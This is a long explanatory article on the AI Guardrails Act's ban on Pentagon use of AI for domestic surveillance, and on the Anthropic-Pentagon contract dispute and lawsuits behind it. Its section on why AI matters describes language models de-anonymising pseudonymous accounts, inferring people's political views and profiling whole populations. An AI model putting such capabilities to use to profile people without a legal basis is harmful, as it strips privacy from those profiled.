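# The AI Guardrails Act's ban on Pentagon use of AI for domestic surveillance

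## The bill, the department it binds and the existing rules

The *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* is a U.S. Senate bill that would set three limits on how the Defense Department may use artificial intelligence. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former CIA analyst and Pentagon official, introduced it as S. 4113 on March 17, 2026. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Armed Services, where Slotkin has a seat. She had no cosponsors at that point, according to NBC News' *Sen. Elissa Slotkin introduces bill to draw red lines for AI use*, and the trade publication MeriTalk found no companion bill in the House.

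The five-page bill opens by urging the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively, then lists what the department may not do with it. The department may not use AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Autonomous weapons may not use lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The secretary of defense may waive that rule for a particular system, for up to a year at a time, by certifying to Congress that extraordinary circumstances require the waiver.

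The remaining prohibition, the surveillance clause in Section 2(b)(2), would stop the department from using AI for the "monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" of people or groups in the United States "without an individualized, articulable legal basis". The bill does not define that last phrase, but it roughly means a legal ground that an official can state and that concerns the particular person or group. A second sentence would forbid using AI solely to watch activities that the First Amendment protects, such as speech and assembly. The secretary's waiver power does not cover the clause, which has no expiry date.

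In her office's press release, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), Slotkin said that Congress was behind in setting "left and right limits" on AI, a military term for the edges of a soldier's field of fire, and that the Pentagon was the place to start. She was also responding to a recent dispute. The department had just broken with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, after Anthropic refused to allow Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Slotkin told NBC News that the government would now spend a year and a great deal of money removing Anthropic's software from classified systems because of a dispute that a statute could have settled. She meant the bill to shape the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, and by June she expected the Senate's draft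 for 2027 to include her text, as she told NOTUS for *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*.

Her office does not present the surveillance clause as a new right. Its one-page summary, *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), names the First, Fourth and Fourteenth Amendments, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the National Security Act of 1947 as laws that already protect people from this kind of intrusion, and describes the clause as reinforcing them. (The Fourteenth Amendment in fact binds the states; the matching limit on federal agencies comes from the Fifth.)

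On February 26, before the bill existed and during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, department spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that it "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans" and called such surveillance illegal, the news agency AP reported. The department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, agreed and saw no need for further restrictions. "We're not the FBI, we're not the Department of Homeland Security", he told the technology publication Pirate Wires.

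If all of this is true, the surveillance clause would not restrict anything the department wants to do, and it is hard to see why the department would oppose it. Parnell's stated objection was to a company that would "dictate the terms" of military decisions, which does not apply to a law passed by Congress. But none of the main laws on the subject defines "mass surveillance". *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, an article in Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, argues that the government leaves two large activities out of the term: buying Americans' records from data brokers, and running foreign intelligence programs that sweep up Americans' messages without a warrant. If so, Parnell could be sincere even if the department does a good deal that most people would call surveillance.

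### What the Defense Department contains

The bill binds only the Defense Department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War. The department includes the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and in the process picks up many that Americans send or receive, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which studies foreign militaries. The armed services also have their own intelligence branches, whose work includes counterintelligence, the search for spies and leaks, at home and abroad.

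Besides their intelligence branches, the services run the Army Criminal Investigation Division, the Naval Criminal Investigative Service and the Air Force Office of Special Investigations, which investigate crimes that involve service members, bases or military property. Their cases also involve civilians, including contractors, spouses, witnesses and sometimes suspects.

National Guard members ordinarily answer to the governor of their state. When a president calls them into federal service, they become part of the Army or the Air Force, and a ban on the department's use of AI would then cover them.

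S. 4113 would not bind the FBI, which belongs to the Justice Department, or the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the immigration and border agencies. It would not bind the CIA either. All of them could keep using AI as they do now. This looks like a serious gap, since Just Security names Homeland Security and Justice as the key agencies so far in the administration's efforts against Americans who oppose its policies. The same article also gives a reason to worry about the Pentagon. The administration has designated foreign groups as terrorist organizations, and an American group with even a thin connection to one of them can become a subject of foreign intelligence work, which is part of the Pentagon's job in a way that ordinary policing is not.

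### The rules already in force

When someone says surveillance is "already illegal", the strength of that protection depends on which rule forbids it and who can remove that rule. A constitutional right stands until the country amends the Constitution or the courts change their reading of it. A statute stands until it expires or Congress repeals it, which takes a vote of both houses and either the president's signature or a veto override. Executive policy is much easier to change, because a president can revoke an executive order in an afternoon and a secretary can replace a department's manual without asking Congress.

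The Constitution's **Fourth Amendment** binds the military as well as the police. It forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and it requires warrants to rest on probable cause and describe the place to search and the people or things to seize. Most of the modern argument is about what counts as a search. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain days or months of a suspect's phone location records from a phone company, as the UNC School of Government explains in *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). On June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Court reached the same result for a few hours of location data. Bomboy (2026) writes in *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection* that such a request now generally requires a warrant. Both cases concern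 records that the government demands from a company, and agencies maintain that records they buy are different.

**The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act** (FISA), a 1978 statute, governs electronic surveillance inside the United States for foreign intelligence purposes. Ordinarily the government must show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court probable cause that its target is a foreign power or the agent of one. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, removes that requirement for foreigners abroad. The NSA chooses the targets, and American companies must hand over the targets' communications, including those with Americans. The court approves the program's procedures but has no part in choosing targets, as Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* points out.

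Section 702 lapsed in June 2026 for the first time since its passage. Collection continues because the law allows it until the court's yearly authorization expires, as McDaniel (2026) explains in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. The current authorization runs to March 2027, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). In November, Section 702's supporters wanted to renew it before the new Congress arrived, Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. They hoped to do so through the defense bill, according to Baratta (2026) in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*.

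**Executive Order 12333 and DoD Manual 5240.01** are executive policy. The order, which President Reagan signed in 1981, sets general rules for the intelligence agencies and covers collection that FISA does not, most of it overseas. No court supervises that collection, and the order permits agencies to gather data in bulk, without naming a target. The manual applies the order inside the Defense Department. It sets out when intelligence staff may collect, keep and share information about a U.S. person, which includes citizens, lawful permanent residents, and organizations or companies that are made up of them or incorporated in the United States. DoD News (2016) announced the current version as an update of procedures from 1982, and the DIA (2021) ranks it among the department's most consequential policy documents. A July 2026 copy of the department's list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still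 shows the text of August 8, 2016, with no changes.

**The Posse Comitatus Act**, passed in 1878, makes it a crime to use the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force to enforce the law at home, unless the Constitution or an act of Congress allows it. The best-known exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets a president send troops against an uprising. Courts have mostly read the 1878 law as a ban on hands-on policing, such as arrests and searches. It does not apply to Guard soldiers under a governor's command. It is also not a privacy law. Another statute lets the military give civilian police information it collects during normal operations, so the act restricts military analysts much less than soldiers who police the public directly.

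The Pentagon's assurance rests partly on law and partly on policy, which an administration can revoke quickly. In 2024 President Biden issued a memorandum and a framework on the use of AI in national security. The Trump administration rescinded both on June 5, 2026, Just Security reports, and its replacement requires respect for civil liberties and privacy law without explaining how agencies are to show it. Anthropic had worried, NBC News reported, that a later administration could revoke the guidelines the department was asking it to rely on. Slotkin's bill is meant to put such guidelines into law so that a defense secretary could not revoke them alone.

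The bill's weapons provision cites a Defense Department directive by number and date, which would hold the department to that text even if a secretary later withdrew it. The surveillance clause cites no directive or manual, so its force would depend on its own wording and on whatever law officials offered as the legal basis in a given case.

### Why AI matters here

All of these rules predate today's AI models. For most of the time they have been in force, surveillance was also limited by how much material people could read, though no law set that limit. An agency could hold more phone records, messages and reports than its staff could ever get through, and most people in the files were safe in practice because no analyst had time to look.

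Software had begun to erode that protection well before chatbots. Intelligence agencies were already using platforms such as Palantir's Gotham to merge streams of data and reconstruct a person's routines and contacts. But those tools mostly linked datasets through a shared name or telephone number, and analysts first had to sort the information into categories. A large language model, the kind of system behind Claude and ChatGPT, can process unsorted reports, transcripts and social media posts. It can extract facts, infer things the writer never stated, and connect an anonymous text to a named person by its style and content. Just Security cites studies in which such systems matched pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and identified some participants in a set of interviews from which researchers had removed identifying details.

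An analyst can also start with a trait rather than a name and ask for everyone who has it. The article's examples are a request for people likely to join a protest against the immigration agency ICE and one for people likely to organize an anti-abortion rally.

In The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), David Bader, a professor at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, says that building profiles of millions of Americans used to be "computationally impractical" and is now trivial. He probably overstates the role of computing, given what Gotham and similar software could already do. The shortage was of trained people. His conclusion still holds, though, because fewer analysts can now cover far more material.

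Errors are a separate worry. Just Security mentions a study of five language models that overestimated the chance that their own answers were correct by between 20 and 60 percent, and it warns that analysts may defer to answers that sound confident. Some of its evidence concerns a model from 2023, and the models now on sale are far better. Better models should put fewer innocent people on a list by mistake, but they would also make the list more complete, which would not address objections to having a list at all.

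The existing rules fit this situation awkwardly because many of them apply when the government acquires information. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* are about obtaining records, and the surveillance court approves procedures for a program of collection. Even the rules for public material work this way. The *Army Directive 2025-15 (Use of Publicly Available Information for Intelligence Activities)* (2025) treats it as "research" when intelligence staff merely look at public information about a person, and as "collection", subject to Manual 5240.01, once they copy, save or use it. That distinction is harder to apply to a model that runs through a million pages and returns a paragraph than to a person reading a web page, though "use" would presumably cover the model. For data on the open market there is often no such distinction, and Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) notes the lack of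 federal limits on what the government may do with information it can buy. The surveillance clause would apply later, when the department uses AI on the data, "regardless of the origin of the data used".

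## What the surveillance clause says, phrase by phrase

The surveillance clause is 72 words long. Its main sentence bans certain uses of AI unless the department has a legal basis for them. A second sentence, about First Amendment activity, adds a ban that applies even with a legal basis. The U.S. Senate's official text defines only one term, "artificial intelligence", so officials and courts would have to interpret the others.

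### "Artificial intelligence"

The bill takes its definition of AI from a 2020 law, now in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024). AI is defined as a machine-based system that can, for objectives people set, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Under this definition, such systems perceive an environment, use automated analysis to turn what they perceive into models, and use the models to come up with options.

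Language models fit this definition, but older software is harder to classify. If an analyst types in a phone number and a database returns every record that contains it, the computer hasn't predicted or recommended anything, so the search is probably not AI, even if the database holds the call records of everyone in Ohio. If the software compares a "Jon Smith" in one file with a "Jonathan Smyth" in another and reports an 87 percent chance that they are the same man, it has made a prediction and probably counts as AI. The statute treats machine learning as one application of AI, which suggests that a scoring system can qualify even if a programmer wrote all its rules by hand.

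A lawyer who wanted a narrower definition would argue that software must do everything described in the sentence on how AI systems work. Record-matching software does not "perceive" much in the ordinary sense. But a language model that reads stored text does not obviously perceive an environment either, and excluding language models would defeat the purpose of the bill.

So the clause restricts the use of AI, and some very intrusive surveillance does not need AI. An analyst who looks up every phone that was in a city square is running an ordinary database search. The clause probably would not cover that search, although the result could reveal more about the phones' owners than a chatbot's summary of their posts. People would also argue over whether the clause covers products that combine ordinary searches with AI. Slotkin's bill has no equivalent to the definition in President Biden's 2023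 executive order on AI, since revoked, which counted a system as an "AI system" if it ran "in whole or in part" on AI.

The ban also applies only to "using" AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office promises in its press release that safeguards will cover the whole life of a system, from development and testing onward. But the department could presumably build a tracking model without breaking the clause, as long as it did not test the model on real people in the United States. It could probably also accept a list of names that Homeland Security had produced with its own AI, because the department would not be using the AI itself.

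### "Monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting"

In everyday English, monitoring is watching over time, tracking is following someone's movements, and profiling is building a description of a person from scattered facts. Targeting has two meanings within the department. A pilot's target is something to strike, while an NSA analyst's target is someone whose messages the agency wants to collect. The bill does not specify which meaning applies, and most likely both count.

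The list does not include collecting, buying, storing or sharing data. The department could gather large amounts of information about Americans, and the clause would become relevant only when someone used AI to process it.

Much of the work analysts give a language model is translating, summarizing or searching, which none of the four words names. The ban covers AI "for the monitoring" of people, so whether it covers a translation presumably depends on what the translation is for. A model that translates every message a man in Detroit sends for six months, so that an analyst can read them each morning, is part of an effort to monitor him, while one that translates a single letter from Detroit is not monitoring anyone. The same test applies to summaries. A summary of everything in the files about one shipping clerk is a profile even if the analyst calls it something else, while a summary of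 a 300-page report on the shipping industry is harmless.

The clause is hardest to apply to searches for a trait. Just Security gives the example of an analyst asking a model to identify people in a dataset who hold "unAmerican" views, and it cites studies in which language models accurately inferred people's politics from writing that did not state them. If the dataset covers 100,000 people and the model returns 40 names, it is unclear whether the department has profiled 40 people or all 100,000.

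The larger number seems right, because the model had to assess everyone to pick out the 40. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about searches in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the phone location case. "Whether something is a search does not depend on what it finds", Justice Elena Kagan wrote in the Court's opinion. That rule concerns the Fourth Amendment and would not bind anyone reading this bill. An official could reply that nobody sees the model's assessments of the other 99,960 people, so nobody has profiled them. The dispute matters because if only the 40 count, the department needs a legal basis only for them, and by then the model's output may have supplied one.

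### "Individuals or groups in the United States"

The clause would protect people based on where they are, regardless of citizenship. It would cover a French tourist in Chicago, a student on a visa, an immigrant without papers and a Chinese diplomat in Washington, but not a U.S. citizen who lives in Berlin. Senator Elissa Slotkin's press release describes a ban on using AI to spy on "Americans", and her office's one-page summary calls the subject "domestic mass surveillance", but the words "American", "citizen" and "mass" do not appear in the clause.

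Like most intelligence rules, Executive Order 12333 and Manual 5240.01 give their main protections to U.S. persons, wherever they are. An American in Berlin would keep those protections and gain nothing new from the clause, but a foreign tourist in Chicago would gain a good deal.

A test based on location would also be hard to apply. If a woman from Boston spends a weekend in Toronto, it is unclear whether the department may use AI on her movements there once she is back home. Analysts also often cannot tell where the owner of an online account is. Section 702 allows for this uncertainty by letting the government target foreigners "reasonably believed" to be abroad, but the surveillance clause makes no allowance for honest mistakes.

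Leaving out "mass" makes the clause stronger. Parnell's assurance that the Pentagon has no interest in mass surveillance depends on what he thinks "mass" means, but applying the clause doesn't require deciding how much surveillance counts as "mass." A program that profiled ten million people would violate it, and so would one investigator who used a military AI system to follow his ex-wife.

### "Without an individualized, articulable legal basis"

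The phrases discussed so far determine when the department needs a legal basis. How much the clause protects people depends on what counts as a legal basis, and the phrase has a weak reading and a strong one.

On the weak reading, an official needs only to name a legal authority that applies to the person. Suppose officials at an Army base want a model to watch the social media accounts of the 20,000 people who live within five miles of its fence. The department has authority to protect its bases, so an official can write a statement for each resident that names the person and cites that authority. A language model could write all 20,000 statements.

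On the strong reading, the official needs facts about Lopez herself that distinguish her from the neighbors, such as an online post asking what time the guards change shift. Living near the fence would not be enough.

The word "articulable" supports the strong reading, because lawyers know it mainly from *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), which Oregon State University reprints in *Exceptions to the Warrants Rule*. A Cleveland detective saw two men walk past the same store window repeatedly, suspected that they were planning a robbery, and frisked them. One of them, John Terry, had a gun and was convicted of carrying a concealed weapon. The Supreme Court upheld the frisk 8–1, but it required officers to justify such an intrusion with "specific and articulable facts" rather than a hunch. "Individualized" also supports the strong reading. The word would add almost nothing if any authority were enough once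 someone had attached a name to it, and courts try not to read statutes in a way that makes words redundant.

But the clause requires an articulable *legal basis*, not the articulable *facts* that *Terry* requires. Congress has used the *Terry* formula elsewhere, for instance in the law on government access to stored email records, so Slotkin's drafters could have copied it. Her office's claim that the clause "reinforces" existing protections also fits the weak reading better, since a new factual test for every use of AI would go well beyond those protections. At least one outlet, Responsible Statecraft, read the bill this way too, describing it as a ban on spying on people "without a legal reason".

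The strong reading fits the words better, mostly because of "individualized", but it does not settle how much an official must know. The clause adopts neither reasonable suspicion, the fairly low standard from *Terry*, nor probable cause, a higher standard that *Chatrie* restates as a "fair probability" that a search will turn up contraband or evidence of a crime. It does not even require suspicion of wrongdoing, so a signed consent form from someone who wants a security clearance would presumably satisfy it.

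"Articulable" also means only that an official must be able to state a basis. Nobody has to write it down, approve it or show it to a judge. The detective in *Terry* had to defend his reasons in court because prosecutors wanted to use the gun as evidence. Most people profiled by a military model would never find out, so no one would ask for the reasons, and an official who was asked could come up with some afterward.

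The clause protects **"individuals or groups"** but requires an "individualized" basis, and it is unclear how that applies to a group. The group might count as a single body, so that good evidence that a charity in New Jersey works for a foreign government would give the department a basis for monitoring the charity. Or the department might need a separate basis for each person it monitors, including the charity's volunteers.

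Criminal law supports the second answer. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police had a warrant to search a tavern whose bartender they suspected of selling heroin. They also searched the customers, including Ventura Ybarra, about whom they knew nothing except that he was there. The U.S. Supreme Court held that being near a suspect does not justify a search and that probable cause must be "particularized with respect to that person". If the same rule applied to the clause, a member's presence on the charity's mailing list would not justify profiling them. But the bill does not adopt *Ybarra*, and intelligence agencies have long treated organizations as targets in their own right.

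Investigators often want to search a crowd because they have not identified a suspect. In *Chatrie*, police had a bank robber on video but no name. They obtained a warrant that required Google to hand over anonymous location data for every phone within 150 meters of the bank, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. They narrowed the list, got more data on the remaining phones, and ended with three names. Okello Chatrie's lawyers called the first step a general warrant, the kind of open-ended search that the Fourth Amendment was written to stop. The government replied that it had probable cause to think Google's database held useful information. The Court left the lower court to decide whether the warrant was good enough at each step.

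The clause raises the same problem even when there is no warrant. If the Army used AI to sort through the phones near a base after a theft of weapons, it would have an excellent reason for the search but no individualized reason to include almost anyone in it. The strong reading would seem to forbid this. An official could answer that the crime is the legal basis and the search is how the Army finds the individual, but then "individualized" would describe the result of the search instead of limiting it.

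### "Regardless of the origin of the data used"

Agencies often treat information as free to use once they have it lawfully, because a person posted it in public, a company sold it or another agency passed it on. Under this phrase, the source of the information would not affect whether the ban applies. An AI system's profile based on public posts would need a legal basis just as much as one based on intercepted messages. The phrase matters most for data from brokers.

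An official might still argue that the purchase itself provides the legal basis for using the records, because the department bought them under a valid contract. This argument works only on the weak reading, and not very well even there, because a contract for the records of 50 million phones concerns no one in particular. Neither does a court order that approves a whole program of collection. But the clause does not explicitly rule out lawful possession as a sufficient basis, and one more sentence could have done so.

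### First Amendment activity and the word "solely"

The second sentence begins "In no event", so it applies even when the department has an individualized basis. It forbids using AI "solely for the purpose of" monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting activities that the First Amendment protects. It also covers the lawful exercise of other rights under the Constitution or federal law, which would include voting and gun ownership. The department could not, for example, use AI to list gun owners or people who attend a mosque solely to monitor them.

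The problem word is "solely", which is standard in rules like this one. *Army Defines Legitimate and Questionable Intel Activities* (Federation of American Scientists, 2006) quotes an Army rule that does not authorize collecting information about a U.S. person "solely because of" lawful campaigning against the government's policies. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records in terrorism and spying cases, similarly barred the FBI from investigating a U.S. person "solely upon the basis of" activities that the First Amendment protects.

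A 2013 case shows how little that can mean. The FBI wanted records about a U.S. person whose words suggested sympathy for international terrorism, and Judge John Bates of the surveillance court had to decide whether the investigation rested solely on protected speech. Emptywheel's *John Bates Stamp Lives Up to the Name* (2014) transcribes a passage in which Bates wrote that nothing the FBI attributed to the target appeared to fall outside the First Amendment's protection. The government's own assessment suggested the same. Bates doubted that the target's conduct alone could justify the order.

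Bates approved it anyway. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *BR 13-25 Opinion (FISC 2014)*, the activities of other people could also form part of the basis for the investigation, and those activities were not protected. Bates added in a footnote that "solely" lets an investigation rest partly on protected activity if it has at least one other basis. Just Security's *FISC OKs Section 215 Investigations of Americans, Despite First Amendment* objected that the statute was about the investigation of the American, so the American's own conduct should have decided the matter. This objection is persuasive as a reading of the grammar and matches what most people would expect such a law to mean, but Bates's reading governed the case.

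Slotkin's wording may be weaker still. Under Section 215, an investigator had to point to something the investigation was *based on*, whereas the clause depends on what the AI is used *for*. Suppose the Army uses a model to follow the plans for a march past one of its bases, both to identify the organizers and to decide which gate to close. Managing traffic is a real purpose, so the Army is not using AI solely to monitor speech. Almost any monitoring of a protest will have some second purpose like this. However, the one-page summary from Slotkin's office uses the older wording when it describes existing law as protecting people from monitoring "based solely on" their speech or association.

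A law can be written without the word, as the Privacy Act of 1974 shows. It forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights unless the person consents, a statute expressly authorizes the records, or the records are for authorized law enforcement. These exceptions are broad, but an agency has to fit within one of them and can't justify the records merely by having a second motive.

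The main sentence of the clause still applies to the march, and how much "solely" weakens the protection depends on that sentence. Closing a gate may be a second purpose, but it is not an individualized reason to profile the organizers or anyone who marches with them. On the strong reading, the main sentence would therefore protect most of the crowd, and the weakness of the First Amendment sentence would not matter much. On the weak reading, neither sentence protects the marchers, because an official could cite the authority to protect bases as the legal basis and traffic as the second purpose.

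### What the clause leaves out

The clause does not define its four verbs, the legal basis or the word "groups". It does not require the department to report how it uses AI on people in the United States, record the legal basis in each case, or delete a profile that it should not have made. It provides no penalty for officials who break the rule and gives the people they profile no right to sue, so a lawsuit would need other legal grounds.

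The clause also contains no exceptions, even for base security, military network defense or counterintelligence, where the department routinely looks for threats among people it has no reason to suspect.

The secretary of defense cannot waive the surveillance clause, which is subsection (b)(2). The U.S. Senate text limits the bill's waiver to "the prohibitions under subsection (b)(3)", the rules on autonomous weapons. To waive those rules, the secretary must personally certify, among other things, that the weapon would make no more errors than trained people doing the same job. When a waiver lets the department develop or field a weapon, Congress must receive notice within five days, along with the reasons, the safeguards and the test results.

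The surveillance ban has no waiver, which makes it stricter on paper than a ban with one. But the bill's waiver provision is the only part that would require the department to tell Congress anything. A secretary who wanted to use AI on a crowd in an emergency could not ask for permission, and would have a strong incentive to find that the crowd already met the test. That finding could stay inside the department, perhaps in a classified legal memo. Congress might have learned more under a narrow waiver that required notice than it would under the absolute ban.

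### Whether the clause is too loose or too strict

Civil liberties advocates have good reason to find the clause too loose. The clause doesn't define its central test, and the department's lawyers would be the first to interpret it. They would also know that nobody outside the department was likely to check their interpretation. The government's 2024 policy on commercial data has a similar problem. It promises extra care with datasets that hold a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal information, but as Just Security points out, each agency decides for itself what is substantial.

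The opposite complaint is that the clause would stop work that hardly anyone objects to. Software that defends a military network learns normal activity and flags accounts that behave unusually. That is monitoring, and there is no individualized reason to watch anyone until the software flags an account. Employees can consent when they log in, but an intruder working from an apartment in Denver has not consented. A camera system that reads license plates at a base gate tracks every delivery driver. Army recruiters who use AI to aim advertisements at 18-year-olds in Georgia are "targeting" a group in the United States, at least in the marketing sense. Federal troops who use a model to search drone footage for families stranded by a flood are also tracking people, and few people would want them to stop and find a legal basis for each household.

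A court would probably find that the ban doesn't cover the flood example. It could hold that "monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" refers to surveillance and that a rescue is not surveillance. The network and gate examples are harder to exclude, because in both the department is watching people and intends to act on what it sees.

Both complaints are sound, but they depend on different readings of the same phrase. If any authority the department can name is enough, the recruiters and the gate cameras are allowed, but so is the program that watches 20,000 neighbors of a base. If the department needs facts about each person, the neighbors are protected, but the department would have trouble justifying its network defense. The need to keep the gates and networks running would therefore push the department's lawyers toward the first, weaker reading, even if none of them wanted to spy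 on anyone. Once they had adopted that reading, the department could use it for everything else.

Congress could relieve that pressure by writing the strong test explicitly into the bill and adding narrow exceptions for the routine work. An exception for "counterintelligence" without further detail would be too broad. It could permit much of the surveillance the clause is meant to ban, since an official who suspects foreign influence can describe much of domestic politics as a counterintelligence matter.

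## The Anthropic contract dispute that led to the bill

U.S. defense and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024, and the relationship mostly went well until early 2026. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Defense Department, describes it in detail. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. It began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, in March 2025, and that July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The government's lawyers later cited one problem from 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this.

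Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for other customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms and could not see what department staff typed into Claude, so it would probably never have found out if an analyst had broken them.

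### "Any lawful use"

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform for AI tools. The department told Anthropic to drop its limits and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy in an AI strategy memo. In a section on replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

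A term like this removes the vendor's own limits but does not change the legal ones. Because the law can change during a contract, the vendor also agrees in advance to whatever Congress, the courts and the president later decide to allow.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, traded emails and draft contract language from December 4 to March 4. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that a mistake could kill people. He had a similar concern about surveillance, that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". But he also argued that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". A better model would make that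 problem worse, even though it would fix the reliability problem.

One of two especially damaging incidents was a meeting on December 4. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said there that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but Michael took the offer as a claim to an "approval role" in military operations. His reaction is understandable, since a commander would not want to have to call a software company during an operation.

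The second incident followed the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic put press reports into the court record that said the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the raid. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the break that the company had no objection to that use.

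### The break

By then the argument was public. Amodei had published a long essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and Hegseth had said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". They met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses.

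Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. These threats contradict each other, because the designation implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, while invoking the Act implies that it is too important to do without.

Amodei answered on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department what it wanted. He accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

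At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic" and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

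The paperwork came afterward. Michael approved a four-page risk memo dated March 2, Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received it on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here", but they never closed the deal. Within days the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

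### What a supply-chain risk designation does

The military worries that an enemy could tamper with the things it buys. A foreign intelligence service might hide malicious code in a router that ends up in a command center. Congress has given the defense secretary powers to exclude suppliers who pose this risk, and Hegseth used two of those powers against Anthropic.

The first comes from a provision Congress passed in the defense policy bill for 2011, now Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. It applies when an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system, such as one for intelligence, command or weapons, or "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it. The secretary can keep a risky company from supplying those systems, directly or as a subcontractor. He must first determine in writing that less intrusive measures would not be enough, and he must explain to Congress why.

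Hegseth's post went much further than Section 3252 allows. Taken literally, it would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer its customers' email. The government later conceded in court that no statute supported this part of the order.

The other power comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It defines risk more broadly, covering "any person" who may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, and does not mention an adversary. The secretary must normally give a company notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion, but can act first in urgent cases. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company has 60 days to challenge an exclusion by petitioning the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

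Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes Hegseth's use of these powers against Anthropic as "unprecedented". Besides losing the contract, Anthropic heard from more than a hundred business customers who were worried about working with it. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by at least half and cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

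### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic sued on March 9 in both courts where the law allowed it to. It sued in federal district court in San Francisco over Section 3252 and the orders Trump and Hegseth had posted, and in the D.C. Circuit over the 2018 law. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit, the company accepted that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms, but objected that the government had punished it for its views.

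Judge Lin agreed. On March 26 she blocked the measures while the case continued, rejecting what she called the "Orwellian notion" that the government may label an American company a saboteur for disagreeing with it, as the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* reported. She struck the measures down in her final ruling on August 27.

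Lin's main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speech that the First Amendment protects. Michael's memo was important evidence because he wrote in it that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The limits had been in the contract for two years without anyone calling them a security threat. Lin also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before punishing it.

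The designation also failed under Section 3252. Lin wrote that the law is aimed at covert sabotage, which does not include openly insisting on a contract term. Nothing showed that the department had considered milder measures. The department's rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

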